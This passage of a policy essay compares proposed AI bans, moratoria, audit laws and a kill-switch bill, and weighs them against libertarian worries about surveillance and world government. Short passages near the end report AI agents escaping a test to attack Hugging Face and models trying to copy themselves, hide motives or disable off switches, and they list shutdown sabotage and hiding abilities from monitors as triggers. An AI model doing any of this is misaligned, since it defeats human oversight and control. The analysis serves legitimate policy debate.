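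The definition also has a gap, because it excludes techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as writing better prompts. Developers can make a model more capable without changing its weights by surrounding it with software that lets it plan, use tools and check its own answers. Research on such software would seem to fall outside the definition, even when it increased a model's abilities as much as further training would.

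The drafters expect to revise the boundaries as the science changes. Under the book's treaty, the agency's Director-General could redraw the limits of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would have fifteen members, each with one vote: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Ten members would make a quorum and a majority of those voting would decide, so as few as six countries could keep a change in force.

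Scher and colleagues would concentrate this power further. Their Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, though it could admit others. They argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments must consent to a change. Scientists in all other countries would at first work under research rules that their own governments had no vote on.

A fixed list would soon be out of date, so some power to change the rules quickly is hard to avoid. But a project that was lawful when a researcher began it could then be banned within days. The treaty would be fairer to researchers if it gave them public notice of a new restriction and time to stop before it took effect, except in an emergency.

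Scher and colleagues propose a ban with no set end date. It would last until it was safe to lift, though governments could adjust the thresholds in the meantime.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would instead regulate AI systems mainly by what they can do. Besides the permanent ban on superintelligence and the pause, it would outlaw any system with one of several dangerous abilities.

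The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the text they introduced three weeks later, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to count as superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

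The change matters because leading models arguably already match people in writing, programming and much other office work, which could count as a "broad range". Exceeding people in most domains is a harder test. But "human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and a model might pass one test years before the other.

The definition also covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, and the 3 September summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions only overthrowing it. The change is sensible because a program that spread false rumours about an election might undermine a government without threatening humanity.

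Stan reports that the pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would begin as soon as the bill became law and end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A president who opposed the law could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, but AI companies would have a strong interest in getting the department started.

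After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, so regulators would need access to unreleased models.

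The pause would start at ten times the compute at which the MIRI treaty forbids training altogether:

| Training compute | Example | MIRI treaty | Pause in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | A small academic experiment | No approval needed | Not covered |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A typical notable model of 2023 | Approval and monitoring | Not covered |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B | Forbidden | Not covered |
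| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 and larger models | Forbidden | Paused, then allowed with a charter |

A model below the pause's threshold could still be illegal because of its abilities. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

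Casar considers the first characteristic critical. He told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Reason found that the bill mentions the term only once and does not define it. The bill's wording on automated research is broader than Casar's description, because a system can greatly accelerate research while people still direct every step.

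A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as permanent forced dissolution. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so an engineer who suspected that a model might have a forbidden ability and trained it anyway could be guilty.

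The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models and the destruction of any superintelligence. A model's weights can be copied like any other file, so destroying a system would mean finding and deleting every copy. If the system could disempower humanity, an order to destroy it might come too late. The Act therefore protects against such a system mainly through the pause and the ban on precursors.

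### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026, S. 4214), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. It would not restrict training or research. Companies could keep using their existing data centres, but not install better chips in them.

A site qualifies as an AI data centre if it develops or operates AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill leaves undefined. It also qualifies if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or has liquid cooling for its hardware. Because this second test does not mention AI, it could stop a large scientific computing centre that had nothing to do with language models. The "at scale" test could include a much smaller site.

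The Secretary of Energy would publish a report on every AI data centre each quarter. The bill lists eleven subjects for these reports, including water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, noise, wages and financing. To check the information, the secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. None of the eleven subjects covers what the chips compute or how large a training run they carry out, so the reports would not reveal whether a data centre's owner was training a dangerous model.

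The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and include policies to prevent job losses caused by AI. They would also have to ensure that new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. New data centres would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

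Only the requirement for approval before release deals directly with the safety of AI systems. A developer could prove that its models were safe and still be unable to build a data centre because electricity bills might rise. Congress could also satisfy every condition without limiting the training of more powerful models.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would pressure other governments to adopt the same conditions, including those on labour and the environment. A country with strict rules on AI safety but none on union jobs might still lose access to American hardware.

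### Three projects under these rules

Suppose a mathematician discovers an optimiser that halves the compute needed to train a language model. She tests it on a single computer, far below every threshold for training or chips. Her discovery would very probably be restricted research under the MIRI treaty, because it would let everyone train stronger models within the same compute limit. Publishing it could break the rules even if she never trained a large model.

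The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would probably not restrict her, because she has not built or funded a system with a forbidden ability, and a mathematical paper is not an AI system. A company could then use her method to train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ it would previously have needed, and so avoid the pause. The ban on precursors would still apply if the new model had one of the listed abilities. The Act gives human researchers more freedom than the treaty does, but algorithmic progress could weaken its pause.

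The MIRI treaty would presumably allow most research into how existing models work internally, which helps people understand and correct AI systems. Researchers would not need approval to train a small model that helps interpret another, as long as the training used less than 10²² FLOP. But a paper that identified which parts of a model let it solve long problems might also show developers how to design a stronger one, so some readers could consider it safety research and others restricted research.

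Under the Act, researchers would have difficulty obtaining a model to study. To learn why models deceive people, they need a model that does so, and the ability to deceive is one of the characteristics the Act forbids. Without an exemption for safety research, the ban on possession would prevent them from keeping such a model. MIRI's approach is better in this respect because it lets existing models remain in use while limiting the creation of new ones.

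Most models that only detect tumours in medical scans should need far less compute than a leading language model. Under the treaty, developers could train such a model freely below 10²² FLOP, would need approval up to 10²⁴, and would have to ask for an exception beyond that. Under the Act, the model could outperform every radiologist without counting as superintelligent, because diagnosing scans is only one domain. It would also lack the forbidden abilities and fall well below the threshold for the pause.

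The bill protects specialised medical AI fairly well. Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. But a hospital might use a general-purpose model to read scans, discuss patients' histories and write reports, and that model might also write software, deceive users or help with AI research. If it had a forbidden ability, the bill would ban it even though the hospital used it only for medicine. The legality of many medical products built on general-purpose models would therefore depend on how regulators interpreted the list of precursors.

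### Whether the Act would outlaw existing AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the Act would make today's leading models illegal. It cites Sanders and Casar, who said when they introduced the bill that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. If the sponsors are right about what current models can do, their bill would forbid companies to possess those models.

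A METR study supports part of this argument. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining ability on clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that people could dispute whether this amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill would also ban a system that can "automate" the process, and it sets no minimum degree of automation.

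A court might interpret "automate the process" to mean doing the whole job without people, which would not cover a model that only writes code for human researchers. But the penalties are too severe to leave the meaning unclear. AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments, so almost any very good general-purpose programming model will speed it up. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by specifying a test, such as whether a system can complete a research project of a given length without human help.

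Sanders and Casar leave open the possibility that the ban would apply to some existing models. In the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including the ability of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. Under their plan, the department would supervise the removal of such abilities, so a model could stay in use in a weaker form. This aim is reasonable but difficult to carry out, because a developer cannot easily remove a model's skill at AI research while preserving its skill at ordinary programming.

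The objection is much weaker against the definition of superintelligence itself, which the sponsors had already narrowed. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence and leave present AI alone could keep that definition and drop or rewrite the precursors. But then regulators would lose the power to act before a system became superintelligent, which is what the sponsors want most. A precautionary law has to forbid something that comes before the disaster, but a developer cannot tell from the bill's phrase "could lead to" how long before the disaster the ban begins to apply.

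Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill in statements quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also wants an enforceable agreement with China, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach.

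The Senate referred the data-centre moratorium to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 25 March. Like the Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Casar is already considering a shorter replacement for the Act, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that he proposed in an interview released on 11 November. He thought some Republicans might support it. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Reason reports, Casar pointed to the existing Act, which does not define the term.

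## The case that enforcement would endanger liberty more than AI does

To enforce the MIRI treaty, officials would have to know where the world's AI chips are, what they compute and what researchers are working on. Some critics fear the people who would hold that knowledge more than they fear AI. They argue that control of AI would pass to a few firms and states, that enforcement powers would spread, and that nobody could escape a worldwide authority that abused those powers. Most of these critics were writing about licences or limits on releasing models, which are milder than a ban on research, so not all of their arguments apply to a ban.

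### Control of AI by a few firms and states

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, made the best-known argument about concentrated power. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier AI. Many of the white paper's contributors had links to OpenAI or Google.

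Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff would still have the full model and could retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else would grow. People who wanted the same power would try to steal the weights, bribe an employee or get a seat on the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become the most powerful group in the world.

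For this argument, Howard assumes that AI becomes enormously powerful. If it does not, he expects licensing to do only modest damage. He shares this assumption with those who want a ban, but concludes that a technology this powerful should be open to everyone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think licences would favour the largest companies. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they call the lobbying for licences a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. If the lobbying succeeded, AI companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

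Their longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the objection to "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. Under such a policy, many products would depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread through the world's Windows machines. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access needed for serious safety work.

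These objections apply more directly to Sanders and Casar's bill than to the MIRI treaty. Once the bill's pause ended, only companies with a federal charter could build advanced AI, and the largest firms could most easily afford the approval process. The treaty would stop everyone, so no company could extend its lead by training a stronger model.

The treaty would still leave some power concentrated. The owners of today's strongest models could keep using them while the law barred newcomers from training anything as strong. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first set the rules for every other country. A council with the power to authorise exceptions to the training limit would decide who gets them.

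Howard also argues that developing a model cannot cause harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so the law should regulate uses. This argument would rule out any limit on training. The attack on Hugging Face counts against it, because the attack happened during testing, when a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied.

### How enforcement powers could spread

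Howard expects any effective limit on training to cover home computers. The chips that run computer games can also train models, and he thinks volunteers around the world could connect theirs over the internet to train one together. In a proposal for monitoring AI chips that Howard cites, the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit called policing personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that control would fail without it. Another idea is to build phones and laptops with chips that cannot train AI. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten found that especially frightening, because he did not want his computer's hardware to restrict what he could do with it.

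Narayanan and Kapoor predict "increasingly draconian measures" as training becomes cheaper. Scher and colleagues expect much the same if only training is limited. They hope to avoid this by restricting research too, but that extends the state's control beyond machines to ideas.

In May 2026 the two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The institute defends free speech, and the essay is about licences and limits on release, with no discussion of a research ban as such. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary, and so in need of a stronger justification, if it:

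- restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened;
- burdens people who would not themselves be responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of making law.

A research ban plainly fits the first description but fits the second less well, because in MIRI's account the developer of an escaped system would be responsible for the disaster. An act of Congress would go through normal lawmaking, but the head of MIRI's proposed agency could add to the list of restricted research immediately, subject to later approval.

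Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. If supporters cannot name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan argue, people should expect them to demand more power each time AI improves. AI will also not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. Governments built the system against the spread of nuclear weapons only once, whereas rules of this kind could give them permanent power over what people build, publish and study.

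In two of the essay's historical examples, officials asked for too much and ordinary institutions corrected them. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online, but Congress eventually passed a version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but court rulings and decisions by later officials ended most of the restrictions. By contrast, the surveillance powers that the FBI gained after terrorists began using dynamite kept growing.

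### Telephone records under Section 215

A more recent American case shows how a surveillance power can grow. In October 2001, on the president's authority alone, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2006 it moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law that Congress had passed after the 11 September attacks. Every day, telephone companies sent the agency records of their customers' calls, including calls within the United States. The records gave both phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

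Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain "tangible things" relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that practically all call records were relevant, because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching a complete collection. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at that time heard only the government's side, accepted this reading. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Act, later said that Congress had never intended it to be read that way.

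The court let analysts look up a number only if they had a reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. They could then follow its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each number had 100 contacts, a single search could take in about a million people.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on it in January 2014. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three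 of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about the law. Congress banned bulk collection the following month, and the NSA stopped in November. Under the new system, telephone companies kept the records and the agency requested only those connected with approved targets. It still received more than 150 million records in 2016 from orders with 42 targets. The NSA deleted its collection in 2018 after discovering that companies had sent it data it had no right to receive, and it stopped using the system early in 2019. The legal authority expired in March 2020.

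Critics of a research ban can cite a strong precedent in how officials interpreted the word "relevant". Officials used it to turn a power to request particular records into a power to collect nearly everyone's, and the public could not contest this interpretation because it was secret. The MIRI treaty relies on similarly vague wording, restricting research that would "materially" advance superintelligence. An agency that kept its reasons secret, perhaps to avoid pointing people towards a dangerous method, could interpret that word too broadly as well.

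The NSA case is weaker evidence that powers spread from one purpose to another. The agency collected far more than Congress expected, but still for counterterrorism, and the oversight board found no evidence of bad faith. Public exposure, a court and Congress also ended the programme, although it took fourteen years. An international agency would not answer to any single court or electorate that could do the same.

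### A worldwide authority with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason to fear worldwide institutions in particular. In a summary on the economics site Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian regime must pass power to successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind its rivals, and that contact weakens their belief. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its successors without falling behind and might last far longer than the Soviet Union did.

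In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. He worried that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for creating such a government. He argued that countries uniting against a threat to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger of totalitarian world government.

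People harmed by a national government can sometimes leave, but law professor Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that they could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he guessed that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%, but he considered the danger serious because the result would be so terrible. Supporters of a ban make the same argument about extinction, so neither side can consistently dismiss the other's danger just because it is unlikely.

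The agency MIRI proposes would be much weaker than a world government. It would inspect chips and restrict research, but it would not tax people, run their schools or command their police. A dissident could still flee to another country, though an AI researcher would have less protection because the same research rules would apply wherever she moved. The treaty also preserves rival states and relies on them to watch each other, so the mechanism Caplan describes would not operate. His warning about "movement in the direction of world government" therefore applies mostly to what the agency might become after decades of emergencies.

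### Bostrom's vulnerable world

People on both sides cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

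1. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this might ban research in nuclear physics. It would have to close university departments without explaining why. The excluded students would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed and tell their friends. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. He concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap". The passage helps opponents of a research ban, but the comparison is limited because his bomb needs only household materials, while frontier AI still needs thousands of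 specialised chips.

Bostrom argues that if a technology let individuals cause mass destruction, only extremely effective preventive policing would reliably stop them. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Other dangerous technologies would instead tempt states to cause the destruction, for example by giving an advantage to whichever country struck first. Preventing that would require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate, and watching private citizens might not help at all.

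Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He sees it as a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. He warns that a surveillance system kept in reserve would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if nobody intended to activate it. He thinks a general halt to technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research.

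Critics often leave out these qualifications. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* quotes Bostrom's line about worldwide surveillance as a warning of what such thinking leads to. A reader of another critique, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, commented that it criticised Bostrom for positions he "merely analyzes". The complaint is largely fair, but Bostrom is not neutral, since he says his argument should make people view these powers more favourably.

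Another objection, made in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The objection matters for home-made weapons but hardly at all for superintelligence, because MIRI fears that well-meaning developers will lose control of it.

The amount of surveillance needed to prevent superintelligence depends on how many people could build it. As long as building it takes a vast data centre, only a few companies and states could try, and governments would mainly need an agreement among themselves. If better methods let people build it at home, governments would have to watch individuals, much as they would if the easily made bomb that Bostrom imagines were real.

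### Why supporters expect a ban to need less surveillance

MIRI relies on this difference when it answers the charge that a ban would be authoritarian. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a ban introduced now could be fairly unobtrusive, because the most advanced AI needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. If chips and algorithms continue to improve, a laptop might be enough in ten years. Enforcement would then affect everybody, so people who dislike surveillance have a reason to want the ban early.

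Bostrom thinks a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a cruder one begun in a crisis, when frightened voters would probably accept almost anything.

The argument for acting early is sound as long as the ban on research works. Perhaps tens of thousands of specialists would give up part of their freedom so that billions of people could keep their computers private. But if some specialists continue in secret, or a country outside the agreement keeps improving its methods, the specialists will have given up that freedom and everyone else will still lose their privacy later.

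The book's website also points out that governments already ban some technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The comparison is reassuring about inspections but less so about research, because the chemical weapons ban leaves chemists free to study and publish most of chemistry, while MIRI's list of restricted subjects could cover a large part of machine learning.

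The treaty would bind governments too, according to the same page. MIRI does not want to transfer superintelligence from companies to the state. This answers Howard's main fear better than any licensing system could, provided that the most powerful governments obey. MIRI also argues that superintelligence could give a handful of people power that nobody could challenge. If its makers could control it, they would not need the soldiers, officials and taxpayers that every earlier ruler has depended on.

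### AI as an instrument of surveillance

AI could also strengthen the governments that libertarians fear, even if it never becomes superintelligent. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, but they could hear only as much as human listeners could get through. AI can transcribe, translate and search conversations at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bostrom's panopticon depends on AI because no state could employ enough people to watch every recording.

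The American government and Anthropic clashed over this kind of use early in 2026. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

Supporters of a ban can cite the episode as evidence that a government wanted fewer limits on a tool well suited to surveillance. But Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI companies. A government with legal power over all frontier research would have more ways to punish a company that refused its demands.

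A ban would not remove the surveillance that existing AI makes possible. Today's models can sort messages and recognise faces, and nearly every proposal would let people keep using them. A ban could still keep governments from getting much better tools, such as systems that plan and carry out police work without human officers. Caplan says the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and automated enforcers whose loyalty never weakens would do much to solve it.

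### The probabilities each side needs

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject any attempt to settle the matter by calculation. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the risk from AI, and that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is attractive but hard to apply. People who think AI developers are endangering their lives can say that they, too, are being made to live with the consequences of a belief they reasonably reject, namely that the developers' work is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that nonproliferation may be necessary if future AI is a superintelligence.

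A rough calculation is still useful for finding where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes human extinction without a ban, and *e* the share of that risk a ban would remove. Let *q* be the amount by which enforcing the ban would raise the chance of a lasting world tyranny. If such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and lesser costs and benefits are set aside, a ban reduces the total danger when

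*e* × *p* > *q*

Caplan's 5% covers every route to world tyranny over a thousand years, so it is not a value for *q*. If a treaty raised his figure by a fifth, to 6%, *q* would be one percentage point. The other numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Position | *p* | *e* | Risk of extinction removed | *q* | Does the ban reduce total danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of a ban | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 1 point | Yes |
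| Doubts that AI is so dangerous | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points | 1 point | No |
| Doubts that a ban would work | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points | 1 point | No |
| Fears the enforcers most | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 6 points | No |

The third row shows that an opponent can accept a 10% chance of extinction and still reject the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. At 95%, even so weak a ban would remove 4.75 points of extinction risk, which would outweigh the risk of tyranny it added. The fourth row depends on a much stronger belief about enforcement, that it would add 6 points to the risk of tyranny and so more than double Caplan's own estimate. Someone who thought tyranny only half as bad as extinction, perhaps because people might one day overthrow it, would count those 6 points as 3 and support the ban.

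Counting the risk of AI-enabled tyranny changes the result in the second row. Suppose that uncontrolled development carries a 4% chance of a lasting dictatorship built on AI, and that a ban would remove half of that risk as well. The ban then prevents 2.5 points of danger in total and creates 1, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still favour it to protect liberty. In the third row, the ban still creates more danger than it prevents. It removes only 5% of each risk, or 0.7 points in total, and would have to remove a little over 7% to offset the danger it creates.

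## The case for narrower controls

Many people who take the danger from AI seriously still reject a research ban, most prominently Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a halt might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive the world of great benefits, and that careful developers can make AI safe. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how companies train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed like the odds in a game of dice, so governments should improve those practices instead of forbidding the work.

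The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be safe, or how he would find out if he was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that every relevant country joined. This question matters because Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would carry much less weight if China stopped too.

### Audits by licensed verifiers

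On 23 July 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would license the organisations that check AI developers, but developers themselves would not need a licence. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI treaty. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with the company:

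- Every developer of such a model must report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department and publish an account of the model's abilities and risks when it releases the model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework. An independent auditor checks each year that the company follows it.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the company must also retain a licensed verifier, who judges whether the framework is good enough and can see unredacted records at any time.

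A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The company can demand a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. These limits address much of Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about emergency powers that never end. The law would directly affect few people, since it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, as one sponsor put it in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office.

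The newsletter Policy Gradients argues for licensed verifiers over technical rules written into law, because verifiers can change their methods as AI changes. But they must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as starting at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That may be impossible, because nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance of much larger disasters. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that case-by-case approval could become "safety-washing", in which a dangerous project continues with official endorsement.

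Companies would also choose their own verifiers, and they have an interest in choosing lenient ones. The bill calls only for annual reports on the verifiers' independence. A proposal Anthropic published in June goes further, with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, The Decoder reported.

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the law would no longer cover it. The bill would let officials raise the threshold, but they would need to lower it to keep covering such models. For this reason, Anthropic's proposal would eventually replace compute thresholds with tests of ability.

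Illinois has an audit law of the same kind, the frontier-safety statute SB 315. The FRONTIER Act is meant to override it and similar statutes in California and New York. Amodei thinks a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. His position is safer while nobody knows how strictly the Commerce Department would enforce the Act, although state attorneys general could choose to help collect its fines.

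A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A test before sale would not prevent a model from causing harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

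### A power to switch models off

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to a company that offers others a system built with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

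The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or something milder, after any of these incidents:

- a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides an ability or action from a monitoring system;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

A company that disobeyed could face fines of $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would normally go to court only after that, by which time its customers might have spent a week without a service they relied on. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump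 administration would make the decision, which is a reasonable concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The bill also applies only to technology that a company offers to others. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without having to prove it could turn the model off, unless the secretary widened the definition.

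Shutdown may fail when it is most needed. Semafor notes that researchers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable an off switch. A developer also cannot stop a model once strangers have downloaded its weights. The Act would help with an ordinary malfunction, but a superintelligent system that opposed shutdown could presumably prevent it.

### A coordinated slowdown

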